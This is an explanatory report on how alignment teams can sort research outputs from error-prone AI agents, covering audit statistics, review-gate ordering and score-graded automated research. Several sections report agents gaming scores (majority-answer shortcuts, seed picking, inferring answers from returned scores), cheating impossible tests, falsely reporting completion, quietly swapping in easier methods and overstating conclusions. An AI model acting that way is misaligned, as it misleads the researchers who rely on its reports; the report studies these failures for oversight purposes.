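# Sorting alignment research from AI agents that are wrong half the time

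## What AI research agents produce and how it goes wrong

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers test language models for dishonesty, look inside them for signs of hidden aims, and try training methods that might make them more reliable. They also debate how much this work reveals about models in real use. AI models now do part of the research as agents, which independently plan and carry out steps such as writing code, running experiments and reporting results. Agents work fast and many can run at once, so a team soon has more results than it can read closely. Many of the results are wrong, often in ways that are easy to miss in a quick reading. How much the team can still gain depends first on what the agents produce and how it tends to fail.

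### What happens in a run

A person writes the goal for each run, usually with a budget and a deadline and sometimes with a dataset. The agent works inside a scaffold, the software that lets a language model execute commands, search the web, keep notes and start copies of itself (subagents) for side tasks. The agent reads earlier work, forms hypotheses, writes and debugs code, runs experiments, examines the results and writes them up.

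Kosmos, an AI research agent that Edison Scientific built for data analysis in the natural sciences, runs for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). In each cycle it launches up to ten data-analysis and literature-search tasks, stores summaries of their results in a shared record, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers, and produces three or four reports that cite code or a publication for every statement. A scientist can therefore trace any statement to its source, but tracing all of them would take far longer than the run did.

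An output is one unit of an agent's work that someone must accept or reject. In alignment research, it may be a piece of code (such as a simulated environment for testing a model), a newly trained model, a measured result, a claim about what the result means, or a proof or longer argument. The most ambitious output is an overall safety assessment, which uses many pieces of research to estimate how likely an AI system is to be safe. Each kind of output tends to depend on the ones before it, so a mistake in the code can cause an error in the assessment. In this report, an output is flawed when its main claim does not follow from what the agent did, whether or not it looks right.

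### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Flaws are easier to notice in some tasks than in others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea taken from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. In a crisp task, the criteria are clear, people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Writing the code for an experiment and proving a theorem about a training method are both crisp tasks. Some crisp tasks are also outcome-gradable, which means a score fixed in advance measures success. For example, Anthropic's automated researchers worked to raise a single number in an experiment on training strong models with weak supervision.

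A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Drawing a conclusion from a research paper is one example. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can usually tell a clear write-up of an experiment from a muddled one, even if they can't state the rule they apply. Hard-to-supervise tasks also lack clear criteria, but human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give as a main example deciding how much a test reveals about what it stands for. Researchers cannot release a powerful model where it could do serious harm just to see how it behaves, so they run honesty tests, or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful one. Experts can make errors in the same direction when they judge this, and the data contain nothing that would expose the error.

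Real work mixes the types. Automated red teaming, in which an agent probes another model for bad behaviour, ends in a crisp count of failures. But the agent also chooses which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the total. These choices are harder to check than the count, and someone who checks only the count will miss problems with them.

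### Two open research questions

Most tests of research agents use outcome-gradable tasks, because a program can mark them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted evidence on how agents handle questions that no program can mark. Their work is part of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the project's method: researchers give an agent one long, realistic task, document every human intervention, publish the logs and study the agent's behaviour in detail.

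For this experiment the team found two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. It gave an agent each paper's central question, then asked the original authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. One question, from a paper with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models take on, a subject close to alignment. The other was how to detect when the data a tabular model receives in use has drifted from the data it received before.

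Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from several providers. Each had six days, \$3,000 of credit for model calls, graphics processors for experiments, and access to the open web. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, although nine of eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Their research was poor, and graders gave the persona paper a 2 and the drift paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both scores were clear rejections, and the graders were confident in them.

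Kirgis and colleagues then read the logs and found five recurring failures. First, the agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, rejecting promising hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. Second, they responded to criticism unimaginatively. When AI reviewers objected to the basis of a paper, the agents added caveats and narrowed the claim, and David Africa, one of the persona authors, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting". Third, they did not backtrack from dead ends. The drift agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours and then stuck with a negative result, with more than four days of its original time left. Fourth, they managed their resources poorly, spending less than half of the credit for model calls. The fifth failure was instruction drift, in which agents gradually stopped following rules they had acknowledged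 early in the run. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

A rerun of the drift question with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, reproduced most of this. It spent its budget differently, using up the \$3,000 in a little over two days, most of it before scaling up any candidate solution. One improvement was that it tested its ideas on data with real drift.

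Two questions are a small sample, and the graders, who knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own answers. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement of AI is near. With scores this low, such bias probably did not decide the outcome. It may matter more that the agents had to deliver a paper and could not abstain. Users need to know what an agent is likely to produce under that requirement.

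The rejected papers still each contained a minor finding of interest, and both sets of authors recognised their own early ideas among the agents' first hypotheses. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers is known to make it misbehave broadly. In the persona paper, the agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect.

An earlier study with weaker models had a similar yield. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to turn four machine-learning ideas into papers using a chain of six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to write code and text. Three attempts failed, one during implementation and two when the results were evaluated. The fourth, on detecting attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training, became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that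 required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human passed it, mostly as a borderline case, and its contribution was again a negative result. The system was only partly autonomous, since people chose the four ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers inspired them, ended most failed experiments, and toned down overoptimistic claims in the text.

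### Kinds of error

A reviewer rarely sees the run. The reviewer sees an output, and the failures reach it as errors of several kinds.

The most familiar failures are plain bugs. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set those models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Bugs like this change the results without stopping the program. Trehan and Chopra saw a coding agent make up its own values for settings the plan had already fixed, until the people in charge could no longer tell what conditions an experiment had run under. A human colleague would be unlikely to introduce some of the bugs that agents do. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for hidden scheming as "scheming_test.py",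 where the model under test can read the file name.

In other cases the code runs as intended, but the metric does not measure what the claim is about. The persona agent scored traits such as verbosity with a fixed list of words. Human graders called one of its measures weak and potentially circular, and its own AI reviewer asked how it could distinguish verbosity from topic using a word list.

It is harder to establish that results were picked after the fact. Africa thought that the persona results came from "post hoc choices" and that the main traits looked hand-picked. But when Kirgis and colleagues read the raw logs and code, they found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with attractive claims and dropped them one by one as the tests failed. Subagents did invent or misstate results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught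 all five. Seven of the eleven surveyed collaborators had predicted cherry-picking. So an output can look cherry-picked to an expert when it mostly came from poor choices made openly, and the only way to tell is to read the logs.

Overstated conclusions appeared in nearly every study. The drift agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original drift paper, called this "a huge leap". GPT-6 Astra made a similar leap when its own bug caused runs to return nothing and it presented those runs as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. In such cases the agent's error is in interpreting the numbers, which may all be accurate.

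Agents also report unfinished work as done, or quietly do something easier. One of Trehan and Chopra's failed attempts was to combine two methods so that a model could plan ahead in an unpredictable environment. After 1% of the training steps, the coding agent ran into time limits. It treated the slowness as a fault and rewrote the program around a simpler, standard method, which it described as more efficient and in line with current research. The code then worked, but it no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and they separately list a tendency to declare success despite obvious failure.

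Agents can also do sound work on the wrong question. The drift agent was asked to design a detector and instead argued that none could be built. Better evidence might have made the argument hold, but the team would still have had no detector. Checking only whether an output's claim follows from its experiments won't catch this problem, because the claim may follow. Whether a question was worth asking is also a matter of judgment. The persona agent's AI reviewer dismissed one result as "close to definitional," though it appears to be the same result about style that the team singled out as potentially interesting.

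### What "wrong half the time" means

A single error rate for research agents doesn't show which task the agent had or what the person measuring it counted as one item.

In the Kosmos audit of November 2025, Mitchener and colleagues drew 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge each one without seeing the code or papers behind it. The scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it or find backing in the literature, and as refuted if their own work gave a different answer. Overall, 79.4% of the statements were supported. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature, and 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. The audit is small, and the developers chose the reports. The percentages fit only one set of whole numbers, in which 11 of the 19 interpretations were supported, so the true rate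 for interpretations could plausibly lie anywhere from just over a third to about three quarters. Still, the other studies also found that agents were better at producing results than at interpreting them.

The same audit shows how much an agent's error rate depends on whether one counts its statements or the conclusions built on them. Suppose a conclusion needs three statements to be true, and each is true 79.4% of the time, independently of the others. All three are then true about half the time (0.794³ ≈ 0.50), so the agent gets about a fifth of its statements wrong but half of its conclusions. The result would change if errors shared a cause, because they would tend to occur together.

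Epoch AI's tests show a still wider gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the group gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on which Epoch would grade an employee. Yet Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision.

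A new round followed in November 2026 with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested those two models and four others on its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its index of model capabilities. This is partly because Epoch removes tasks that agents have mastered and keeps those they still fail. Before the October results, for example, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could by then produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

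In the extreme case, nobody can complete the task. Developers give models impossible coding problems to see what they do when they cannot succeed honestly, and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing at release. Bowkis and colleagues cite two such cards from 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task in 29% of samples. Both figures measure how often an agent that cannot succeed hands over something that looks like success. They count different behaviors, so they can't be used to rank the models, and they aren't error rates for ordinary work. Research also includes impossible tasks, because some hypotheses are false and some methods cannot work, and usually no one knows in advance which.

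None of these studies measured the base rate that a team sorting alignment research would most like to know, which is the share of outputs that are sound before anyone checks them. Kosmos analysed data from biology and materials science, Epoch's tasks are those of a small research group, and the CRUX runs and the four attempts together produced a handful of papers. As a rough guess from these studies, current agents are wrong less than half the time on a single analysis or a routine piece of code, about half the time on a claim that interprets several results at once, and more than half the time on a complete paper about an open question.

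## The arithmetic of sorting outputs

Without a measured base rate, a team has to start from a guess. It then has to triage the outputs by deciding which to reject, which to check further and which to use when there is too little time to read everything closely. How well triage works depends on the base rate π, the share s of sound outputs that the check passes, and the false pass rate f, which is the share of flawed outputs that it passes.

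### What one check achieves

Suppose agents hand a team 200 outputs, of which half are sound. A reviewer reads them all and passes 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. The team accepts 90 sound outputs and 30 flawed ones, 120 in total, so 25% of what it accepts is wrong. In general, the share of accepted outputs that are sound is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here, 45% of all outputs are sound and pass, and another 15% are flawed but pass, so the fraction of passing outputs that are sound is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

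Odds are often easier to work with. Before the check, the odds that an output is sound are π/(1 − π), and a pass multiplies them by s/f. The reviewer's s/f is 3, so a pass turns even odds into 3 to 1. A team that wants 95% of its accepted outputs to be sound needs odds of 19 to 1, so at a base rate of one half, s/f must be 19. A reviewer who passes 90% of sound outputs could then pass fewer than 5% of flawed ones. Passing more of the sound outputs hardly helps, since even at s = 100% the limit on f is only 5.3%. The required s/f depends heavily on the base rate. It is 76 if a fifth of outputs are sound and 4.75 if four fifths are.

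*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same formula, in different notation, to published biomedical findings. The share of positive findings that are true is (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α). R is the ratio of true to false relationships among those a field tests, 1 − β is the chance that a study detects a true relationship, and α is the chance that it reports a false one. The two formulas are equal when π = R/(R + 1), s = 1 − β and f = α.

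Researchers conventionally set α at 5%, which looks much stricter than the reviewer's 30%. With even odds and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, 94% of positive findings would be true. Ioannidis argued that the real false pass rate f is higher because bias leads researchers to present a share u of otherwise negative analyses as positive. If u is 10%, f rises to 14.5% and the share of positive findings that are true falls to 85%, about what Ioannidis estimated for a well-run trial of a treatment with an even chance of working. When the base rate is very low, most positive findings are false even with a strict test. In Ioannidis's example, researchers scan 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. A variant that passes is 12 times as likely to be one of the ten as it was before the test, but that probability is still only roughly 0.12%.

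Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, found the argument for the title's claim partly circular, because the model counts even a strong study as only modest evidence. They accepted that the probability of a hypothesis depends on much more than the result of one significance test, and triage relies only on that part of the argument.

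*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that the model comes from the interpretation of medical tests. The model treats every hypothesis as simply true or false, which is a more important limitation here. A team must therefore decide what counts as sound before π has a value. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on 700 problems that a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures listed as open. The agent's own verifier reduced these to 212 possible solutions, a team of mathematicians (mostly not specialists in the relevant areas) reduced them to 27, and experts finally accepted 13. Of the 200 candidates that people could definitely grade, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. The base rate after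 the agent's verifier was therefore 31.5% if "sound" means technically correct, and 6.5% if the solution must also answer the question Erdős intended. The reviewer in the example would raise the first figure to 58% and the second to 17%.

### What a second check adds

Suppose a second reader, with the same s and f, checks the 120 accepted outputs. If the two readers make their mistakes independently, 81 sound outputs and 9 flawed ones remain, so 10% of the 90 are wrong. A third such reader would raise the sound share above 95%, but by then the team would have rejected 27 of the 100 sound outputs.

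If the readers instead share a blind spot, and the second misses every flaw that the first missed, all 30 flawed outputs survive and the second reader rejects another 9 sound ones. The team keeps 111 outputs, 27% of them wrong, which is slightly worse than after the first reading alone.

| Checks so far | Sound outputs left | Flawed outputs left | Share wrong | Total hours at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
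| None | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| One reader | 90 | 30 | 25% | 200 |
| Two readers, independent errors | 81 | 9 | 10% | 320 |
| Two readers, same flaws missed | 81 | 30 | 27% | 320 |
| Three readers, independent errors | 73 | 3 | 4% | 410 |

Real pairs of checks probably fall between these cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If the two readers' misses were that correlated, about 21 flawed outputs would pass both, and about a fifth of the accepted outputs would be wrong. Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges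 on simple questions of inference and found that they provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Shared errors also limit how sound the accepted set can be, however many checks are run. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply to Goodman and Greenland, noted that as a study's other errors shrink, the share of true findings approaches 1 − u/(R + u) rather than 100%. In triage, R would be the ratio of sound to flawed outputs, and u the share of flawed outputs that every available check misses. If u is 10% and half of all outputs are sound, at most 91% of accepted outputs can be sound.

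The share of accepted outputs that are wrong also depends on how the team combines the verdicts. If agents can resubmit a rejected output to the second reader and one pass is enough, 99 sound and 51 flawed outputs get through. That makes 34% of the accepted outputs wrong, a higher share than with a single reader. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated the corresponding effect for repeated studies. If a claim has prior odds of 1 to 10 and is tested by ten studies, each with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, it has about a 20% chance of being true when at least one study is positive and about a 90% chance when at least three are. This calculation assumes that the studies share no bias.

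### How sound is sound enough

Whether 75% or 90% is good enough depends on what the team will do with the output. Let V be the gain from using a true finding and L the loss from using a false one. An output with probability p of being sound brings an average return of pV − (1 − p)L if the team uses it and nothing if the team ignores it. Using it pays when

p > L / (V + L)

Some leads take little time to test, such as an agent's suggestion that a certain training method deserves a small experiment. If a good lead saves nine hours of work and a bad one wastes an hour, the threshold for trying a lead is 10%. Even among the 80 outputs that the reviewer rejected, 10 are sound, which is 12.5% and still above the threshold. Reading the outputs first would not change any decision, so the team should skip that step and try every lead.

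A claim that supports deploying a model has a much higher threshold. If acting on a false claim loses 19 times what acting on a true one gains, the threshold is 95%, which neither one reader nor two independent readers can reach. If it loses 99 times as much, the threshold is 99%. Nobody can put a precise figure on L for a deployment decision, but the rule needs only the ratio of L to V. At a base rate of one half, a pass justifies using an output only if s/f is greater than L/V. The threshold also depends on how the output is used, so a lead that the team adopted at 50% needs a new decision before anyone cites it in an overall safety assessment.

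The time it takes to check a paper complicates the choice. Doctors face a similar problem, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for it, one between withholding treatment and ordering a test, and one between testing and treating without a test. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, built a similar model in which readers can ignore a paper, verify it with effort c, or trust it. Verification in the model is perfect, and it is worthwhile only when the paper's chance of being correct lies between c/V and 1 − c/L, where V is the value of a correct paper and L is the loss from trusting a wrong one. No such range exists for the lead that wastes only an hour if it is wrong, because checking it also takes an hour. For a claim that takes an hour to check, is worth 100 hours if true, and wastes 1,900 if false, the range runs from 1% to over 99.9%,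 so the team should almost always check.

In Kuhle's model, c is the value of whatever else the reader could have checked, so it rises as the number of papers grows. As c rises, the range worth verifying narrows from both sides. When writing a paper takes almost no effort, readers verify almost none of the papers and accept or ignore the rest on the author's reputation alone. An alignment team in that position would in effect accept outputs according to which model wrote them.

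### Reviewer weeks and the order of gates

The first reading of 200 outputs, at an hour each, takes 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. Few people can read critically for 40 hours a week, and at 20 hours a week the job takes ten weeks. The second reading brings the total to 320 hours, or about four hours for every sound output the team ends up with. Running 50 to 67 Kosmos runs in parallel could supply 200 reports in half a day.

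Cheaper agents do little to relieve this. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery by AI, considers a fixed budget for generating and checking every candidate. When checking costs far more than generating, checking capacity limits the pace of discovery. For example, if an output costs \$5 to produce and \$100 to check, free production would let the team process only 5% more outputs.

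A better way to save time is to choose the order of the gates, the checks an output must pass one after another. An output has to pass every gate, so the order affects the total time but not which outputs survive. If gate A takes time a per output and passes a share p of the batch, and gate B takes time b and passes a share q, then running A first takes an average of a + pb per output and running B first takes b + qa. A should come first when a/(1 − p) is smaller than b/(1 − q), which means it takes less time per output it rejects. If the checks are independent, swapping neighbouring gates until none are out of order gives the fastest sequence. Mitten and Boothroyd in 1960 and Kadane in 1969 found this rule separately, according to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021).

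Suppose that rerunning an agent's code takes five minutes of staff time and rejects 10% of outputs, which comes to 50 minutes per rejection. The hour-long reading rejects 40%, which comes to 150 minutes per rejection. The two gates take 197 hours with the rerun first and 210 with the reading first. Putting the quickest gate first can waste time, since a five-minute skim that rejects only 2% takes 250 minutes per rejection and should follow the reading. Putting the strictest gate first can be worse, since a two-day replication that rejects half of what it tests takes 32 working hours per rejection. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, compared these orderings in 500 simulations with 50 randomly generated filters each, and neither simpler ordering ever beat the ratio rule.

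With only two gates, the rule holds even if the checks are related, because the comparison uses only each gate's pass rate on the full batch. With three or more, independence matters, and useful checks are never fully independent because they all tend to reject the same bad outputs. This is true even of two readers who make their mistakes independently. The second reader would pass 60% of the original batch but passes 75% of what the first reader accepted, so each rejection takes 2.5 hours at the first reading and four at the second. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that finding the fastest order for related tests is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. One method guarantees an expected time within four times the minimum. A team with five gates has only 120 possible orders, though, and can compare them all using records of past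 batches.

The ratio rule has a more serious weakness for research because it counts every rejection as progress. A low-cost gate that rejected everything would always come first. The team should therefore cap the share of sound outputs that a gate may reject before considering its cost. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) applies this principle to an AI filter for solutions to hard problems, which is designed to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting few valid ones. Under the same cap, it left people with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review, on average, than filters that took a vote among AI judgements.

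### Measuring a check

A team rarely knows s and f and cannot work them out from the share of outputs that pass. A 60% pass rate could come from the reviewer in the example or from someone who passes 60% of outputs at random.

Auditors can estimate s and f by drawing a random sample of both accepted and rejected outputs and examining them much more thoroughly. In the example, a complete audit would find 30 flawed outputs among the 120 accepted and 10 sound ones among the 80 rejected, so s = 90% and f = 30%. Auditing only the accepted outputs would show the 25% error rate but not how much sound work was rejected. The sample must be random because picking suspicious cases would exaggerate the error rate.

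Small audits give only a rough estimate of how often accepted outputs are flawed. If 10 of 40 accepted outputs are flawed, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of accepted outputs are sound, a team would have to audit 59 at random and find no flaws.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) shows why a filter needs audits even when it flags nothing. In one batch of conversations with AI agents that handled customer transactions, an AI judge flagged no defects, while human review confirmed 23. A standard correction for imperfect tests could not help because, with no flags to scale up, it estimated zero defects or fewer.

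When a check does separate good from bad, the same correction can recover the base rate. If a is the share of outputs that pass, then π = (a − f)/(s − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI judge that has the same error rates as the example. A pass rate of 60% gives (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or one half. With these error rates, the raw pass rate overstates the share of sound outputs when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is higher. Estimating s and f requires items that people have already labelled. By the paper's variance formula, narrowing the estimate in the example to a range ten percentage points wide would take more than 600 labelled outputs, three times the batch. Labelling that many is worthwhile only if the team can reuse the labels for later batches with similar flaws.

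Audits also work only if someone can eventually recognise the flaw. On hard-to-supervise tasks, where experts tend to err in the same direction, an auditor who spends longer on an output may still repeat the reviewer's mistake. Planting known errors avoids this problem, because the person who planted an error knows where it is. The team inserts flaws into outputs it trusts, mixes these with the rest and counts how many the reviewer passes. If the reviewer passes 30 of 100, f is about 30%, with a plausible range of 22% to 40%.

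Designing the errors takes some care. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. They used four types of error (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues) at three levels of severity, from a shifted decimal to a contradiction between the abstract and the body. They put at most four errors in each altered copy so that it would resemble a real paper, and they also gave reviewers a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had to discard the first set because it was too easy for AI reviewers. Litvak made harder errors by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions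 of this kind.

The mix of planted flaws may not match the errors that agents make, as both studies acknowledge. Suppose a reviewer passes 10% of outputs with code bugs and 60% of those with overstated conclusions. A test with equal numbers of each would put f at 35%. If overstated conclusions make up four fifths of the real flaws, the true figure is 50%. A team can make the estimate more accurate by planting flaws in the proportions that its audits find, but neither method will reveal how often agents make a kind of mistake that nobody has recognised.

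The false pass rate also depends on the length of the output. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) used a probability model and two fact-checking datasets to show that, with a fixed amount of checking, a pass means less for a longer output. If a reviewer has an hour, enough to verify ten randomly chosen statements, they will miss a single false one half the time in a report of 20 statements and 90% of the time in a report of 100. An f measured on short outputs will therefore be too optimistic for long ones, unless the reviewer gets more time or knows which statements the main claim depends on.

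## The case for research that a score can grade

If a program can score every output, people need to read only the few that score well, so agents can fail nine times in ten without wasting much human time. Researchers working with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, have made the fullest case for organising alignment research this way. They propose giving agents problems with measurable outcomes, using the scores to discard failures, and spending the human time saved on designing evaluations.

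Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents could take over well-specified problems in alignment. The field has more promising directions than researchers, and time spent on these problems leaves less for the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement. With agents doing this work, people would have to find metrics that agents "can reliably hill-climb without overfitting". Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise its score. Overfitting means raising the score by exploiting quirks of the particular test data.

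Anthropic's summary of the same study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), adds an argument about research taste, the intuition for which ideas will work. Current models may lack it, but agents that can run many cheap experiments might find good ideas by volume alone. Anthropic concedes that the study's problem was unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems have no single objective measure of success. It hopes that progress on this problem would help with the others, since a general way to train strong models with weak supervision could also train agents to judge fuzzier work.

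### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem with two models. A weak model, the teacher, labels training examples and gets some of them wrong. A stronger model, the student, learns from those labels, ideally picking up the task without the mistakes. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

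PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's performance and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. As the research group EleutherAI explains, a student that copies its teacher perfectly, errors included, has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. With a teacher at 60% accuracy, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

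Wen and colleagues used two small open models and a task in which the student predicts which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as agents. Each agent had its own workspace, could read the others' findings and code, and could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method reached 0.97. The run cost about \$18,000, or \$22 per agent-hour.

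Some of that difference comes from the set-up. The two researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked. The authors acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data that guides a search and so can no longer judge its result fairly. The nine agents' attempts were not independent either. When all the agents started from the same instructions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and finished at almost three times the human result. They reached more than four times the human result when each had its own vague starting direction.

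The researchers therefore tried the two best methods on new tasks, judging whether solutions to math and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made performance on code worse. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

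The last trial used Anthropic's production training system and a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers chose a method that estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is and corrects the labels using the student's own predictions. It had scored 0.78 on the original task, but in production it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's preferences was too crude, and they tried only one method. The trial is weak evidence against the approach, but it was the only test under realistic conditions.

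### Shortcuts that survive a new test

The agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to learning from a weak teacher. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In the coding data, an agent grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups tended to be right. Agents also ran the code they were supposed to judge, trained with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest, and inferred some answers from changes in the returned score.

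The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, and it recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods. So even proponents of this view do not rely on the score alone, but they report that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

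A common defence against shortcuts is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ from the training data. Wen and colleagues had one for every task, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data still passed. This is probably because the tests changed the problems without changing how the researchers had built the datasets. For code, both sets came from the same collection, with harder problems in the test. If some models write better code than others, knowing which model wrote a solution helps at both levels of difficulty. Likewise, the most common answer can be a good guess for both ordinary and competition problems. A new test exposes a shortcut only if its data lack the pattern that the shortcut exploits. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents work with several datasets during the search, and that people then test the results on entirely new ones.

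### A harness for ten alignment failures

A second study followed much of this advice in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. They include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Agents had to train small open models to stop these behaviours, one behaviour at a time.

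*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes research that a score can grade as comparatively safe to automate because it avoids hard-to-supervise tasks. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later version refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" and drops "reliably" from the title. The change is fair because fallible humans still choose the benchmarks.

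Each run begins with four agents writing a shared survey of earlier methods. Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel. Each agent reads the survey and the results so far, compares a few ideas and picks one. Before any training, it writes a short paper covering the motivation, at least five earlier works, the training objective, the data and the settings. The software freezes this paper and later posts it beside the result, so the agent cannot revise its reasons to suit the outcome.

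Two AI monitors then check the code. One rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from the agent or a larger model. The other compares the code with the write-up and rejects the method if they differ materially, or if the write-up omits something a reader would need to repeat the run. Any later edit to the code requires new approval.

Training takes about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator loads the trained model and scores it on three to five benchmarks. The agent has the benchmarks' names but not their test questions. The evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed on each benchmark. It combines these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root, so a poor result on one benchmark lowers the total sharply. A method that closes 80% of the gap on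 three benchmarks and 5% on a fourth would have an ordinary average of 61% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it closed none of the gap on the fourth, its total would be zero.

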